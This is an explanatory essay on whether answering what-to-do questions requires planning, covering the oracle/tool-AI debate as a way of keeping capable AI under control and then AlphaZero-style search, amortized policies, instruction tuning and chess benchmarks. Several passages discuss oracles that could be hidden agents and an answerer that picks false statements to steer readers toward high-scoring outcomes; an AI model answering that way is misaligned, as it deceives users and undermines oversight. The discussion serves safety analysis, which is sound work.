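# Amortized policies and explicit search in answering what-to-do questions

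## The argument that giving advice requires planning

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on AI safety, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and examines it as one way to keep a very capable system under control. A system that only answers questions has fewer ways to do damage. But some of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle are about what to do, and there is an old argument that a system must plan to answer these reliably, much as it would have to plan in order to act. If the argument is right, an oracle is more like an agent than it appears.

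A visitor who gets off a train and says, "What is the quickest way from here to the hospital?" is asking a prescriptive question, one whose correct answer is an action or plan that would bring about a stated end. "Is the bridge open?" is a descriptive question, which can be answered by looking at the bridge. "How long will the walk take if I cross the bridge?" is predictive, because it is about what follows from an action the visitor has already chosen. A person answering the prescriptive question has to choose the action, and the correct choice depends on the end, so a different end can make a different answer correct even if nothing in the town changes.

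### A town with three routes

Suppose three routes lead from the station to the hospital. The bridge route takes 9 minutes but includes a flight of steps. The market route takes 12 minutes and has no steps, and the ring road takes 17 minutes.

A map with walking times is a simple world model, a representation that predicts what follows from each action in each situation. Given a goal, each route also has a value, which is how good its expected result is for that goal. The bridge has the best value for a visitor in a hurry and about the worst for a visitor in a wheelchair. Someone who uses the map to list the three routes, add up the minutes for each and pick the fastest is planning, which means choosing an action because of its predicted consequences for a goal. This planning is runtime search because it happens after the visitor has asked.

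Now suppose there are signposts at the corners. The visitor reads an arrow and turns, without comparing routes. The signposts amount to a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action (or, in other cases, to probabilities over actions). A neural network can also serve as a policy. It takes the corner and the destination as numbers, passes them through a fixed number of layers, and outputs a turn. One such run is called a forward pass, and in an ordinary network it takes as much computation at an easy corner as at a hard one.

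### The premises

The argument circulates in several versions. Set out in steps, it comes to this:

1. Among all the things a person could do, the actions that would bring about a demanding end are very rare.
2. A system that names such actions reliably, over many questions, does not do so by luck. Some process selects them.
3. Selecting them takes a prediction of what each candidate action would lead to, and a score for that prediction against the end.
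4. People ask about different ends, so the end has to enter the process from outside, along with the question.
5. Therefore a reliable adviser contains a planner that accepts a goal as input.

Let s be the situation, g the goal, W(s, a) the outcome that the world model predicts for action a, and V_g the score of an outcome under goal g. The planner in step 5 returns the action a that maximizes V_g(W(s, a)). Making it serve another goal requires changing only g.

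The case for premise 1 strengthens quickly as the town gets bigger. A walk past ten junctions with three exits each allows 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of turns. If six of those reach the hospital in reasonable time, a visitor who turns at random has about one chance in 10,000 of taking one of them. With twenty junctions there are some 3.5 billion sequences, and a plan for curing a disease has many more than twenty choice points. Premise 2 then follows fairly easily.

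The first problem is in premise 3. If a process picks out rare good actions, we can infer that it selects, but not how or when. The signposts also pick out one of the few good walks. Premise 4 holds only for an adviser that handles a range of goals. If all the signs in a town point to the hospital, they don't need a goal as input.

### Yudkowsky in 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (an AI safety organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a system which only answers questions still needs goals "in order to decide how to think". He was replying to people who kept proposing such systems, called oracles, because they thought oracles would need no goals. He argues that an oracle has to plan what to learn, condense its sensor data, find an answer among all possible responses and, as he pictures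 it, rewrite its own code until it is intelligent enough to give useful answers. Random settings of the computer's memory would be extremely unlikely to do all this, so he concludes that a strong optimization process must be at work. He measures the strength of such a process by how small a target it can hit in how large a space.

The goal in this argument is the oracle's own goal of answering well, not the visitor's goal of reaching the hospital, so the same reasoning would cover "Is the bridge open?" The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Oracle AI* states the argument in terms of beliefs. An oracle could believe many things, and few of them are correct, so some method must have selected the correct ones. If that were enough to show planning, it would also show that a bathroom scale plans, since a scale displays one correct number out of many.

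In Yudkowsky's best example, someone who is asked the time glances at a watch and says "7:30", with no sense of pursuing a goal. The reply depends on a functionally optimized brain, a watch the person bought, and a skill of turning the head that goes back to infancy. The example does show that answering questions always depends on optimization, but here too the optimization was over long before anyone asked.

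The 2008 post comes closer to advice proper when Yudkowsky imagines typing in a very demanding prescriptive question: "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" An oracle that could answer would have to contain a solution to the whole problem of building a benevolent AI, so it is hard to see how using one would save any work. Yudkowsky claimed that making an oracle behave as its proposers imagine is a large unsolved problem, not that oracles are impossible.

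### The exchange over "tool AI" in 2012

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. One part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, argued that the institute overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

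Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two instructions each. The first instruction is the same for both: calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what else would have scored well, whereas an agent carries out A. Karnofsky therefore accepted that a tool contains a planner. The shared instruction is the formula above, with P as the score and D as the material for the predictions. In an earlier exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, he had spelled it out as a loop: build a scoring function from the user's request, predict the outcome of each possible action, keep the best action, and report it. He denied that such a program wants anything, calling talk of "wanting" here a category error, and he saw no reason to expect deception from an instruction to display results.

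Karnofsky also answered the claim that an oracle must plan how to acquire knowledge. He argued that a tool treats its data set as fixed, and if more data would help, it can output that fact and leave people to collect the data. He found the 2008 passage vague and complained that it did not deal with ordinary software, practically all of which runs in tool mode. At the top of his original critique, he printed a comment from Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, who agreed that the institute had not answered the point about tools in clear argumentative writing, though Muehlhauser seems to have thought the point itself mistaken.

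Karnofsky's case assumes that intelligence involves separable steps of considering several actions and scoring each one, an idea he found intuitive but did not hold with high confidence. If so, a programmer can remove the instruction to execute and keep a readable list of options with their scores. But a system that produces its answer without such a list has no obvious point at which to separate the options from their execution.

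Yudkowsky replied the same year, objecting to the idea of planning as a loop over all options. Real route planners use methods such as A*, which extends the most promising partial routes first, guided by an estimate of the distance still to go, instead of checking every route. On open-ended problems no method gets near the best possible answer, so the result depends on which answers the method can easily reach as well as on how it scores them. In the case of the Rubik's Cube, by his account, mathematicians and programmers spent 15 years establishing that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 producing a program that solves any position in at most 20. They did this by working out the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms, and an oracle that was to outdo them would have to do that kind of research too. The planner inside a really good adviser would therefore be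 much larger than a loop over options.

He also objected that reporting a plan is not a trivial last step. If the score covers what happens after the user reads the answer, the wording of the answer is one more action to optimize, and a false statement that steers the reader toward a high-scoring outcome can score higher than a true one. Karnofsky's definition excludes this, because his reporting step maximizes nothing. The two men can both be right, because "it only makes suggestions" describes both a planner that simply displays its plan and one that chooses its explanations for their effect on the reader.

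### Armstrong's use of oracles in 2013

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on which final goals it can have. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version that excludes goals of crippling complexity and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. In one of his arguments, someone builds an oracle that accurately predicts the consequences of decisions and connects it to a human-level AI with some goal G. The AI uses the oracle to predict the consequences of each available decision, then chooses the one that best serves G. Together, the two form a superintelligent AI with goal G. So anyone who denies that superintelligent systems can have such goals must also hold that nobody can build such an oracle.

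Armstrong's argument requires less than the five-step argument does. His oracle only answers predictive questions, and the attached AI chooses what to do, so the oracle needs a world model that others can query but no planner. However, someone still has to think of the candidate plans, a problem he does not discuss. A questioner of ordinary ability would take a long time to ask about 3.5 billion walks one by one, so the oracle and the AI together may fall well short of the best plan for G unless the oracle can also help narrow down the candidates.

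Elsewhere in the paper, Armstrong does assert something like premise 3. He writes that any superintelligence must be able to look ahead, design actions, predict their consequences and choose the best one. He argues that denying orthogonality implausibly implies that nobody could repurpose those planning abilities. Yet he also observes that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans lack a clear and separate utility function (a stored scoring rule that a programmer could remove and replace). For such systems he turns to other methods, such as an internal overseer that punishes the rest of the system whenever it neglects the assigned goal.

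### Two conclusions that come apart

Writers draw two conclusions from this, often together. The first is that the goal is interchangeable, so whatever finds the best way to the hospital will also find the best way to anywhere else, for any purpose. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post made this point by imagining someone who asks even a benevolent oracle how to take over the world and gets an answer that would work.

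The other conclusion is that an answerer already poses the hazards of a planner. Yudkowsky held that a powerful optimization process that does not share its users' values is frightening even if it only answers questions. In a later dialogue, *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker named John thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search itself, and that people mistakenly attribute it to an AI deciding and doing things. The narrator concludes that the problem also arises for an oracle that merely outputs plans that would work. In the town example, the wheelchair user who asks only for the quickest way gets the route with the steps, because "quickest" leaves out something the asker cares about. That omission is fairly harmless, but a plan that could change a country would leave out more of what the asker cares about.

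Interchangeable goals do not entail hazardous plans, or vice versa. A system with a single goal built into every part of it would be useless to anyone with another purpose, but its plans would still disregard whatever that goal omits. A pocket route-finder accepts any destination and endangers hardly anyone. So a finding that some network resists being given new goals would be evidence against interchangeability, but not against the hazard.

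Part of the dispute over the hazard is about definitions. LessWrong's version of *Oracle AI* reports a taxonomy that divides oracles into "True Oracular AIs", which have goals because true AIs are goal-oriented agents, and "Oracular non-AIs", which presumably need not have goals because they don't count as AI. Karnofsky had already objected to an older paper that defined AI as a system with goals. Such a definition doesn't establish what is inside a machine that gives good advice. Some people do make a substantive claim about the machines themselves. Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, assumed that engineers had already made oracles safe and argued that a rule allowing advanced AI only to put pixels on a screen would be easier to check than rules for agents. A commenter replied that nobody knows how to build an oracle that is not secretly an agent. In 2022 Byrnes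 added a note saying that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

### The objection from policy networks

Trained neural networks look like counterexamples to premise 3. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, contains a network that gives every legal move a probability, and its top move is often strong even with the program's search switched off. An instruction-tuned language model, which has been further trained to follow requests, can give sound advice on a burnt hand without first writing out rival treatments and comparing them. It produces the advice through forward passes, with no identifiable list of candidates or scored outcomes. Such systems are amortized policies, which do the work of finding good actions during training and then produce them directly. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later retrospective on the 2012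 dispute, records some astonishment at how much general ability had arrived in systems that it calls "extremely non-agentic". That label is now out of date, since developers run language models as agents, but the astonishment was reasonable because the five-step argument implies that a broadly competent adviser without a planner should not exist.

### Three senses of "requires planning"

Does the objection succeed? That depends on what "requires planning" means, and people have used the phrase in at least three senses.

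The argument can mean that giving advice requires planning at the moment of answering. The visitor with the map and Karnofsky's loop both plan this way. This is a claim about what happens between question and answer, so testing it requires examining the computation. The signposts are a clear case of good advice without such planning.

The claim can also mean that planning happened somewhere in the history that produced the answer. Before the signs went up, a surveyor walked the routes, timed them and chose. Yudkowsky's watch is another example. The claim is much easier to defend in this sense, but it also tells us much less about the adviser, because a town with signposts does not contain a surveyor. If the bridge closes, the signs still point to it. The history doesn't have to include planning in the strict sense either. Walkers who keep to whatever way proves shortest can wear a good path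 across a field without anyone having compared routes on a map, and natural selection, which Yudkowsky cites as a powerful optimization process, hits very small targets without foresight. Such cases satisfy premise 2 but are counterexamples to premise 3.

Planning also has a purely behavioral sense, in which the answer varies with the goal and with the consequences of actions, as a planned answer would. One can test for this by asking for the school instead of the hospital, or by closing the bridge, and seeing whether the advice changes in the right way. Armstrong similarly defines goals by behavior. On his definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a system that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. By that standard, a town with signs to the hospital on every corner has the goal of getting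 people there. Most people will find this too generous, because the signs work from different starting points but don't adjust to any other change, whereas interchangeability requires good answers across a wide range of goals.

There can be too many situations to store an answer for each one. In a town with 200 corners, three destinations and 50 streets that may each be open or closed, painting one arrow for each combination of corner, destination and closures would take 600 times 2^50 arrows, or nearly 700 quadrillion. A compact system that gave the right turn in nearly all of those cases would have to compute it from the streets and the destination, though not necessarily by listing routes and scoring them.

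## How a network learns to give good actions directly

No one could paint an arrow for each of the 700 quadrillion combinations of corner, destination and closed streets, but an engineer could run a slow route planner on a few million of them and fit a neural network to the planner's answers. If the fit is good, the network will give the right turn for most of the other combinations in a single forward pass.

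Beren Millidge names the two halves of this procedure in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture. The slow planner is a direct optimizer, which computes a new answer for each situation and can usually find a better one if it has more time. The network is an amortized optimizer, which only evaluates a mapping it has already learned. "Amortize" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over many uses.

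### Solving each case or fitting one function

The mathematics is clearest in Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. Let x be a case, y a possible answer and f(y; x) the cost of that answer in that case. In the town, x is the corner, the destination and the list of closures, y is a route, and f is the number of minutes. Direct optimization solves

y*(x) = argmin_y f(y; x)

and starts again for every x. Amortized optimization picks a function ŷ_θ, such as a network with adjustable weights θ, and chooses θ once for the whole population of cases. There are two main ways to choose it:

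- Regression minimizes the average of ‖y*(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖², the squared distance between the network's answer and the true solution. It requires solved cases.
- Objective-based training minimizes the average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x), the cost of the network's own answers. It requires no solved cases, but it does need some way to tell which change in the weights would lower the cost.

Regression can fail badly when a case has several good answers. Suppose a fountain stands in the middle of a road, and passing it one meter to the left is as good as passing it one meter to the right. If the solved examples contain both in equal numbers, the answer with the smallest average squared error is an offset of zero, which leads straight into the fountain. A policy that outputs probabilities avoids this because it can give each side a probability of one half. Regression also ignores how serious an error's consequences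 are. Objective-based training accounts for them, but it can get stuck at an answer that no small change would improve.

In both cases, Amos calls a model fully amortized if it has no access to f after training. Such a network may still pick the move with the highest probability. This is a kind of maximization, but it is over the network's own output and doesn't involve predicting what would follow from the move.

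The term came into machine learning from statistics, where Amos traces it to work on variational inference, including papers from 2013 and 2014. Suppose a statistician sees a blurred handwritten digit and wants to know which hidden causes, such as the slant of the pen, probably produced it. The exact probabilities usually take too much computation, so she can instead take a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and adjust its mean and spread until it fits as well as it can. Ordinary variational inference repeats this adjustment for every digit, while amortized inference trains one network to output the mean and spread from a digit. In one of Amos's examples, solving a batch of 1,024 such problems from scratch took 8 seconds, and the network reached the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

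This network learns without solved examples, because its training improves the fit of its own outputs. Millidge's description of amortized optimization as learning from a dataset of successful solutions is therefore too narrow to cover the method that gave the idea its name. He also applies the term "amortized" to reinforcement learning methods that never compute a solution, so he seems to need a broader definition.

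Millidge also argues that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized one would reach the best statistical estimate of the solution given its training data. If that data contains only failed attempts at a problem, more computation will make the amortized optimizer better at predicting failed attempts. How much this limitation matters depends on where the data comes from.

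### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero produces its own training data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and an estimate v of the position's value, between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then uses both outputs to find a better move than the policy alone would give.

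The details of the search come from AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out in full. For each move a in a position s, the program stores a visit count N, an average value Q and the network's probability P. It then repeats three steps, and one round of them is called a simulation:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U, then do the same in the next position, until the path leaves the stored tree. The bonus U is c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)), where the sum runs over all moves in that position and c is a constant.
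2. Run the network once on the new position. Store its move probabilities as the P values there, and take its v as the evaluation.
3. Go back along the path, adding one to each N and averaging v into each Q, with the sign reversed wherever the opponent was to move.

The bonus is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice depends increasingly on the averages. A move with no visits has no average yet, and AlphaZero treats it as a draw, according to the *Alphazero Primer* in the documentation of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine. Leela starts an untried move somewhat below the average of the position it comes from.

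Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At equal visit counts, A's bonus is six times C's, so the search looks at A first. Suppose that after 100 simulations the moves have 20, 70 and 10 visits and average values of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25. With c = 1, the bonuses are:

- A: 0.6 × 10/21 = 0.286, for a total of 0.336
- B: 0.3 × 10/71 = 0.042, for a total of 0.342
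- C: 0.1 × 10/11 = 0.091, for a total of 0.341

B therefore gets the next simulation by a narrow margin. This is planning in the strict sense. The tree supplies candidate actions, the search uses the game rules that the programmers built in to predict the consequences, and the value output scores them.

### Training the network on the search

During training, AlphaZero plays against itself. It runs 800 simulations for each move and picks moves in proportion to their visit counts. When the game ends, the program has a record of every position, with the visit fractions π and the final result z. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

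(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

where p_a is the network's probability for move a. The first term trains the value output to predict the result. The second is the cross-entropy between the visit fractions and the policy, and the last keeps the weights small.

In the example, the visit fractions are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cross-entropy loss is −(0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.102 + 0.843 + 0.230 = 1.175 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss can't reach zero, because the target is spread over three moves. A network that matched the target exactly would have a loss of 0.802 nats, so training can reduce the loss by at most 0.373 nats.

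The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the network's probability minus the target, which is +0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and zero for C. If training subtracted each slope from its score, the probabilities would become about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, and the loss would fall to 0.924. Real training changes the scores indirectly, by changing weights that the network uses for every position, so a correction here also changes the policy in similar positions, including ones that no search has examined.

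The visit counts depend on the network's initial probabilities as well as on how good the moves are. In the example, the search gave C a value of 0.25 and A only 0.05, yet C's target is half of A's because C started with a low probability and so received few visits. Some of the network's old biases therefore carry over into its new training data, and removing them may take many rounds. Silver and colleagues replaced a quarter of the probability at the root of AlphaGo Zero's search with random noise to make sure that the search could try moves to which the network gave a low probability.

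AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million games, according to Silver and colleagues. At roughly 800 simulations per move, that would be about 3.5 trillion simulations if an average game lasted 100 moves, counting both players. After training, the policy can choose a move with one run of the network instead of roughly 800.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same scheme for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. The slow tree search is the expert, and a fast network, the apprentice, learns to imitate it. The improved apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies this as a form of approximate policy iteration, in which a program alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Expert iteration improves the policy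 with a tree search that looks many moves ahead, rather than the single step used in the simplest versions of policy iteration.

In any one round, the expert sets an upper bound on the apprentice, but that bound rises as the expert improves. When Anthony and colleagues added a trained apprentice to a plain tree search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search won only 56%. Later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts, even without using search. Millidge's limit, that an amortized optimizer can only model its data, still applies, but it is much less restrictive when the data keeps improving.

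One limit is that the program needs a world model it can search. A board game provides an exact one. Another is that the network may fail to reproduce what the search finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies chess puzzles that Leela's policy network gets wrong even though its training target, the visit counts of a search, would put almost all the weight on the solution. Many of these puzzles call for a sacrifice. The paper attributes the errors to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

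### Copying a separate engine

A simpler method leaves out the feedback. In distillation, an existing engine labels a large collection of positions once, and a network learns to reproduce the labels. ChessBench, a public dataset of positions labeled by the chess engine Stockfish, was made for this purpose. The optimizing is again done by search in the strict sense, since Stockfish looks ahead. Silver and colleagues report that the version AlphaZero played against examined about 70 million positions a second.

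Anthony and colleagues tested how well a network could copy a search in Hex before they added any feedback. They recorded the moves chosen by a plain tree search, with 10,000 simulations per move, in 100,000 positions. One network learned to predict only the chosen move. Another learned to predict the visit fractions, the share of simulations that went to each move. Both missed the chosen move about 47% of the time, yet the network trained on visit fractions was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, their visit fractions are close, so training penalizes confusing them less and concentrates on positions where the choice matters.

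A network that copies an expert also makes mistakes that lead to positions the expert would never have reached. If the training data contains only positions from the expert's games, the network hasn't been trained on these. Anthony and colleagues therefore used the network's own play to generate another 300,000 positions and the search to label them, which added 120 Elo points. Using a single forward pass per move, the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, a result consistent with an even match.

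A network may not always match the search this closely. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to copy a tree search on Atari games, in which the network performed much worse than the search despite training on 800,000 moves. Even a perfect copy would inherit all of the engine's misjudgments. Without a stronger engine in the next round, further training gives the network no better moves to copy.

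### Learning from results without a tree

Networks can also learn good actions when nobody has searched for them. In policy-gradient methods, the policy plays by drawing actions from its own probabilities. If the result is good, training makes those actions more probable, and if it is bad, less probable. The oldest version, REINFORCE, changes the weights in proportion to

R · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

where R is the result of the game, π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient is the direction in which the weights have to move to raise that probability.

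Suppose the same three moves have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program plays B and wins. With R = +1, the update changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, times a step size. After a loss, the signs reverse. If B wins 55% of its games, the updates mostly cancel, leaving an average of a tenth of a single update. The program would have to play B about 400 times before a 55% record was two standard errors above an even one. Millidge mentions this high variance as a drawback of policy gradients. In AlphaZero, a search of 800 simulations provides a much more detailed signal for every position.

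DeepMind's DeepNash, for example, uses no tree search at any stage. It plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces from the other. Hidden pieces make search difficult because a player doesn't know which position to start searching from. DeepNash started with no human games and learned by playing against itself, using a relative of the policy-gradient rule designed to approach an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, also used reinforcement learning without tree search, but it first learned to imitate recordings of human games, so its training drew on any planning those players did.

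DeepNash learned by trial and error. Many such methods include a second network that predicts the expected result, and training compares the actual result with that prediction to reduce noise. But the prediction only affects how the weights change. This is optimization without planning, because no part of the program compares the predicted consequences of several actions and picks the best.

Trial and error can only reinforce what the policy tries. If a winning plan takes three unusual moves, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.001, the plan turns up about once in a billion attempts. A tree search might find it in the first position where it works. Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE in Hex, starting both from the same network and averaging over five training runs. Expert iteration reached stronger policies with fewer network evaluations and varied little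 between runs. They argue that in REINFORCE the network has to discover plans as well as generalize them, while expert iteration leaves the discovery to the search. They were testing their own method, on a small board with exact rules that are fast to simulate, so the comparison favors search. It is weak evidence about Stratego, or about problems with no usable world model.

### Instruction tuning

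The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 had a policy network that first learned to predict human experts' moves, and then improved through policy gradients. Instruction tuning of language models usually follows the same order. A model that has already learned to predict text goes through two further stages, of which OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known early example. First, people write good answers to a set of requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people rank several of the model's own answers to the same request, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more probable. The quantity that the second stage increases, for a request x and an answer y, is

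r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where r is the predicted rating and π_ref is the model from the imitation stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that model, and β sets how strict it is.

When such a model advises holding a burnt hand under cool running water, some of the optimizing behind that advice happened when doctors compared treatments, long before anyone built a language model. The person who wrote the training answer may have planned it or may simply have remembered the advice. At the rating stage, a rater who reads four answers, imagines what would happen to someone who followed each, and prefers the one with the best outcome is planning in the strict sense, although she does it in her head and during training. If she prefers the answer that sounds most confident, she isn't planning, and the ratings don't show how she chose. The reinforcement learning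 that follows is trial and error, as in DeepNash, with the predicted rating in place of the result of a game.

The imitation stage is limited by its human examples. Millidge considers asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contains no such textbook, only present-day people's guesses about what one might contain, so a model that predicts text more accurately will reproduce those guesses more faithfully. He says a model could still reach a correct answer by generalizing wrongly, but he expects this to become less likely as models improve.

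Research on Go provides evidence of such a limit. Silver and colleagues trained a network to predict human players' moves and compared it with the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, using the same search for both. The imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day of training.

Training on ratings can make a language model better than the people who wrote its examples, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. But the improvement stops where raters can no longer tell good advice from bad. If a financial plan has a flaw that will appear only after ten years, a rater who misses the flaw will score the plan as highly as a sound one, and training will reinforce both. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check of the answer, but the model still has to produce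 a correct answer occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce.

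## How strong game networks are without search

Board games make it possible to measure how much of a program's strength comes from its network and how much from its search, because the same network can play with the search on or off. The usual unit of strength is Elo. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A gap of 100 points gives the weaker player an expected score of 36%, and a gap of 400 points gives 9%. Ratings depend on which opponents a player has met, so numbers from separate tournaments are only loosely comparable.

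### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could learn to approximate the results of Stockfish's search. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 then spent a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in each position, which produced the 15.3 billion labels of the ChessBench dataset. This would have taken about 24 years on a single machine.

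Each label is the estimated percentage chance of winning after a given move. Stockfish evaluates positions in hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted an evaluation c into a percentage with the formula 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 c)). A one-pawn advantage becomes a 59% chance, and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%. They divided the percentage scale into 128 equal bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin from a position and a move. The largest transformer has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. To choose a move, the program runs this network once for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted percentage.

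The network can't be playing from memory. Only 1.3% of the 10,000 puzzle positions in the test set also appear in the training data, yet the network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of the puzzles. Almost every full game also soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded before.

Larger networks were stronger, but with diminishing returns. Networks of 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters reached tournament ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. In smaller experiments that kept the number of parameters fixed, adding layers beyond about 16 didn't help. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy of Stockfish is still out of reach, and they don't know whether a bigger network would be enough or a different design is needed.

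### The same networks with search

Their tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela, each in three versions. One version plays the policy's top move. Another uses the value output to score the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score. The third runs the full tree search with 400 simulations. Every pair of programs played 400 games. The last column of the table applies the Elo formula to the rating gap between each searchless player and the searching program it is part of or learned from.

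| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Expected score against the searching version or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 270M | no | 2299 | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | yes | 2711 | 99.8% | |
| AlphaZero, policy only | no | 1777 | 56.1% | 1.8% |
| AlphaZero, value only | no | 1992 | 82.0% | 6.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% | |
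| Leela, policy only | no | 2292 | 88.6% | 3.7% |
| Leela, value only | no | 2418 | 95.9% | 7.4% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% | |

AlphaZero's policy is rated 693 Elo points below the full program, so it would be expected to score about two points in a 100-game match against it. Leela's policy would be expected to score fewer than four against its own full program. These two comparisons isolate the effect of search better than any others in the table, because both sides use the same network. Comparisons between different programs also reflect differences in the network's inputs, training and size.

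A good enough network without search can play nearly as well as an older program that searches. Leela's value network without search is rated 52 Elo points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, which corresponds to an expected score of 43%. Adding search to the Leela network raises its rating by 440 points. Better networks have therefore raised the level a program can reach without search, but they haven't made search redundant.

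Search can also be fast. On the researchers' hardware, a 400-simulation search took 116 milliseconds per position, about as long as Leela's value network took to score the legal moves one at a time (117 milliseconds). The search used that time much more effectively because it searched the promising moves more deeply and mostly skipped the rest. A single run of the policy took about 4 milliseconds.

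The gap was wider still in Go. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the full AlphaGo Zero program at 5,185 and its network without search at 3,055. The formula implies that the network would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program, but this estimate is unreliable over so large a gap. A rating of 3,055 is still very strong. It is less than 100 points below the rating they gave the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015, which used search.

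### A borderline case

It is debatable whether the ChessBench network plays without search, because the program around it lists the candidate moves, gets a score for each and picks the highest. This is almost exactly the loop Karnofsky used to describe a tool, including the readable list of options and scores. It is also planning in the strict sense, if a predicted chance of winning counts as a predicted consequence.

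But the program never works out which position a move would lead to, or what the opponent might reply. If a sacrifice pays off only five moves later, the network has to account for that in a score it computes in one forward pass. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call the program a depth-one move selector, meaning it compares the available moves without looking further ahead.

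In the town, this would be like a screen at every junction that shows how many minutes away the hospital is by each exit. A visitor who reads three numbers and takes the exit with the smallest one is choosing by predicted consequences. But nearly all the work is in producing the numbers rather than comparing them, and the network produces them by amortization.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly. Given the same number of training examples, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than networks that score the available moves. They suspect the labels are mostly responsible, since the name of the best move carries no information about how good the other moves were. AlphaZero's and Leela's policies avoid this handicap because they learn from the share of a search's visits that each move received. Even so, choosing moves by value instead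 of policy gains 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. So comparing all the available moves once adds perhaps 100 to 200 points, and a search that follows them further adds over 400 more.

### Two ratings for one player

In fast games on Lichess, the 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2895 in 174 games against people and 2299 in 228 games that were almost all against other programs. The claim that it plays at grandmaster level is based on the higher rating. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player with the higher one would be expected to score 97% against a player with the lower one, so at least one of them is a poor guide to the network's general strength.

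Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested:

- People usually resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing won games.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two groups have drifted apart and their ratings may not be comparable.
- The network makes an occasional tactical mistake, which programs punish more reliably than people do.

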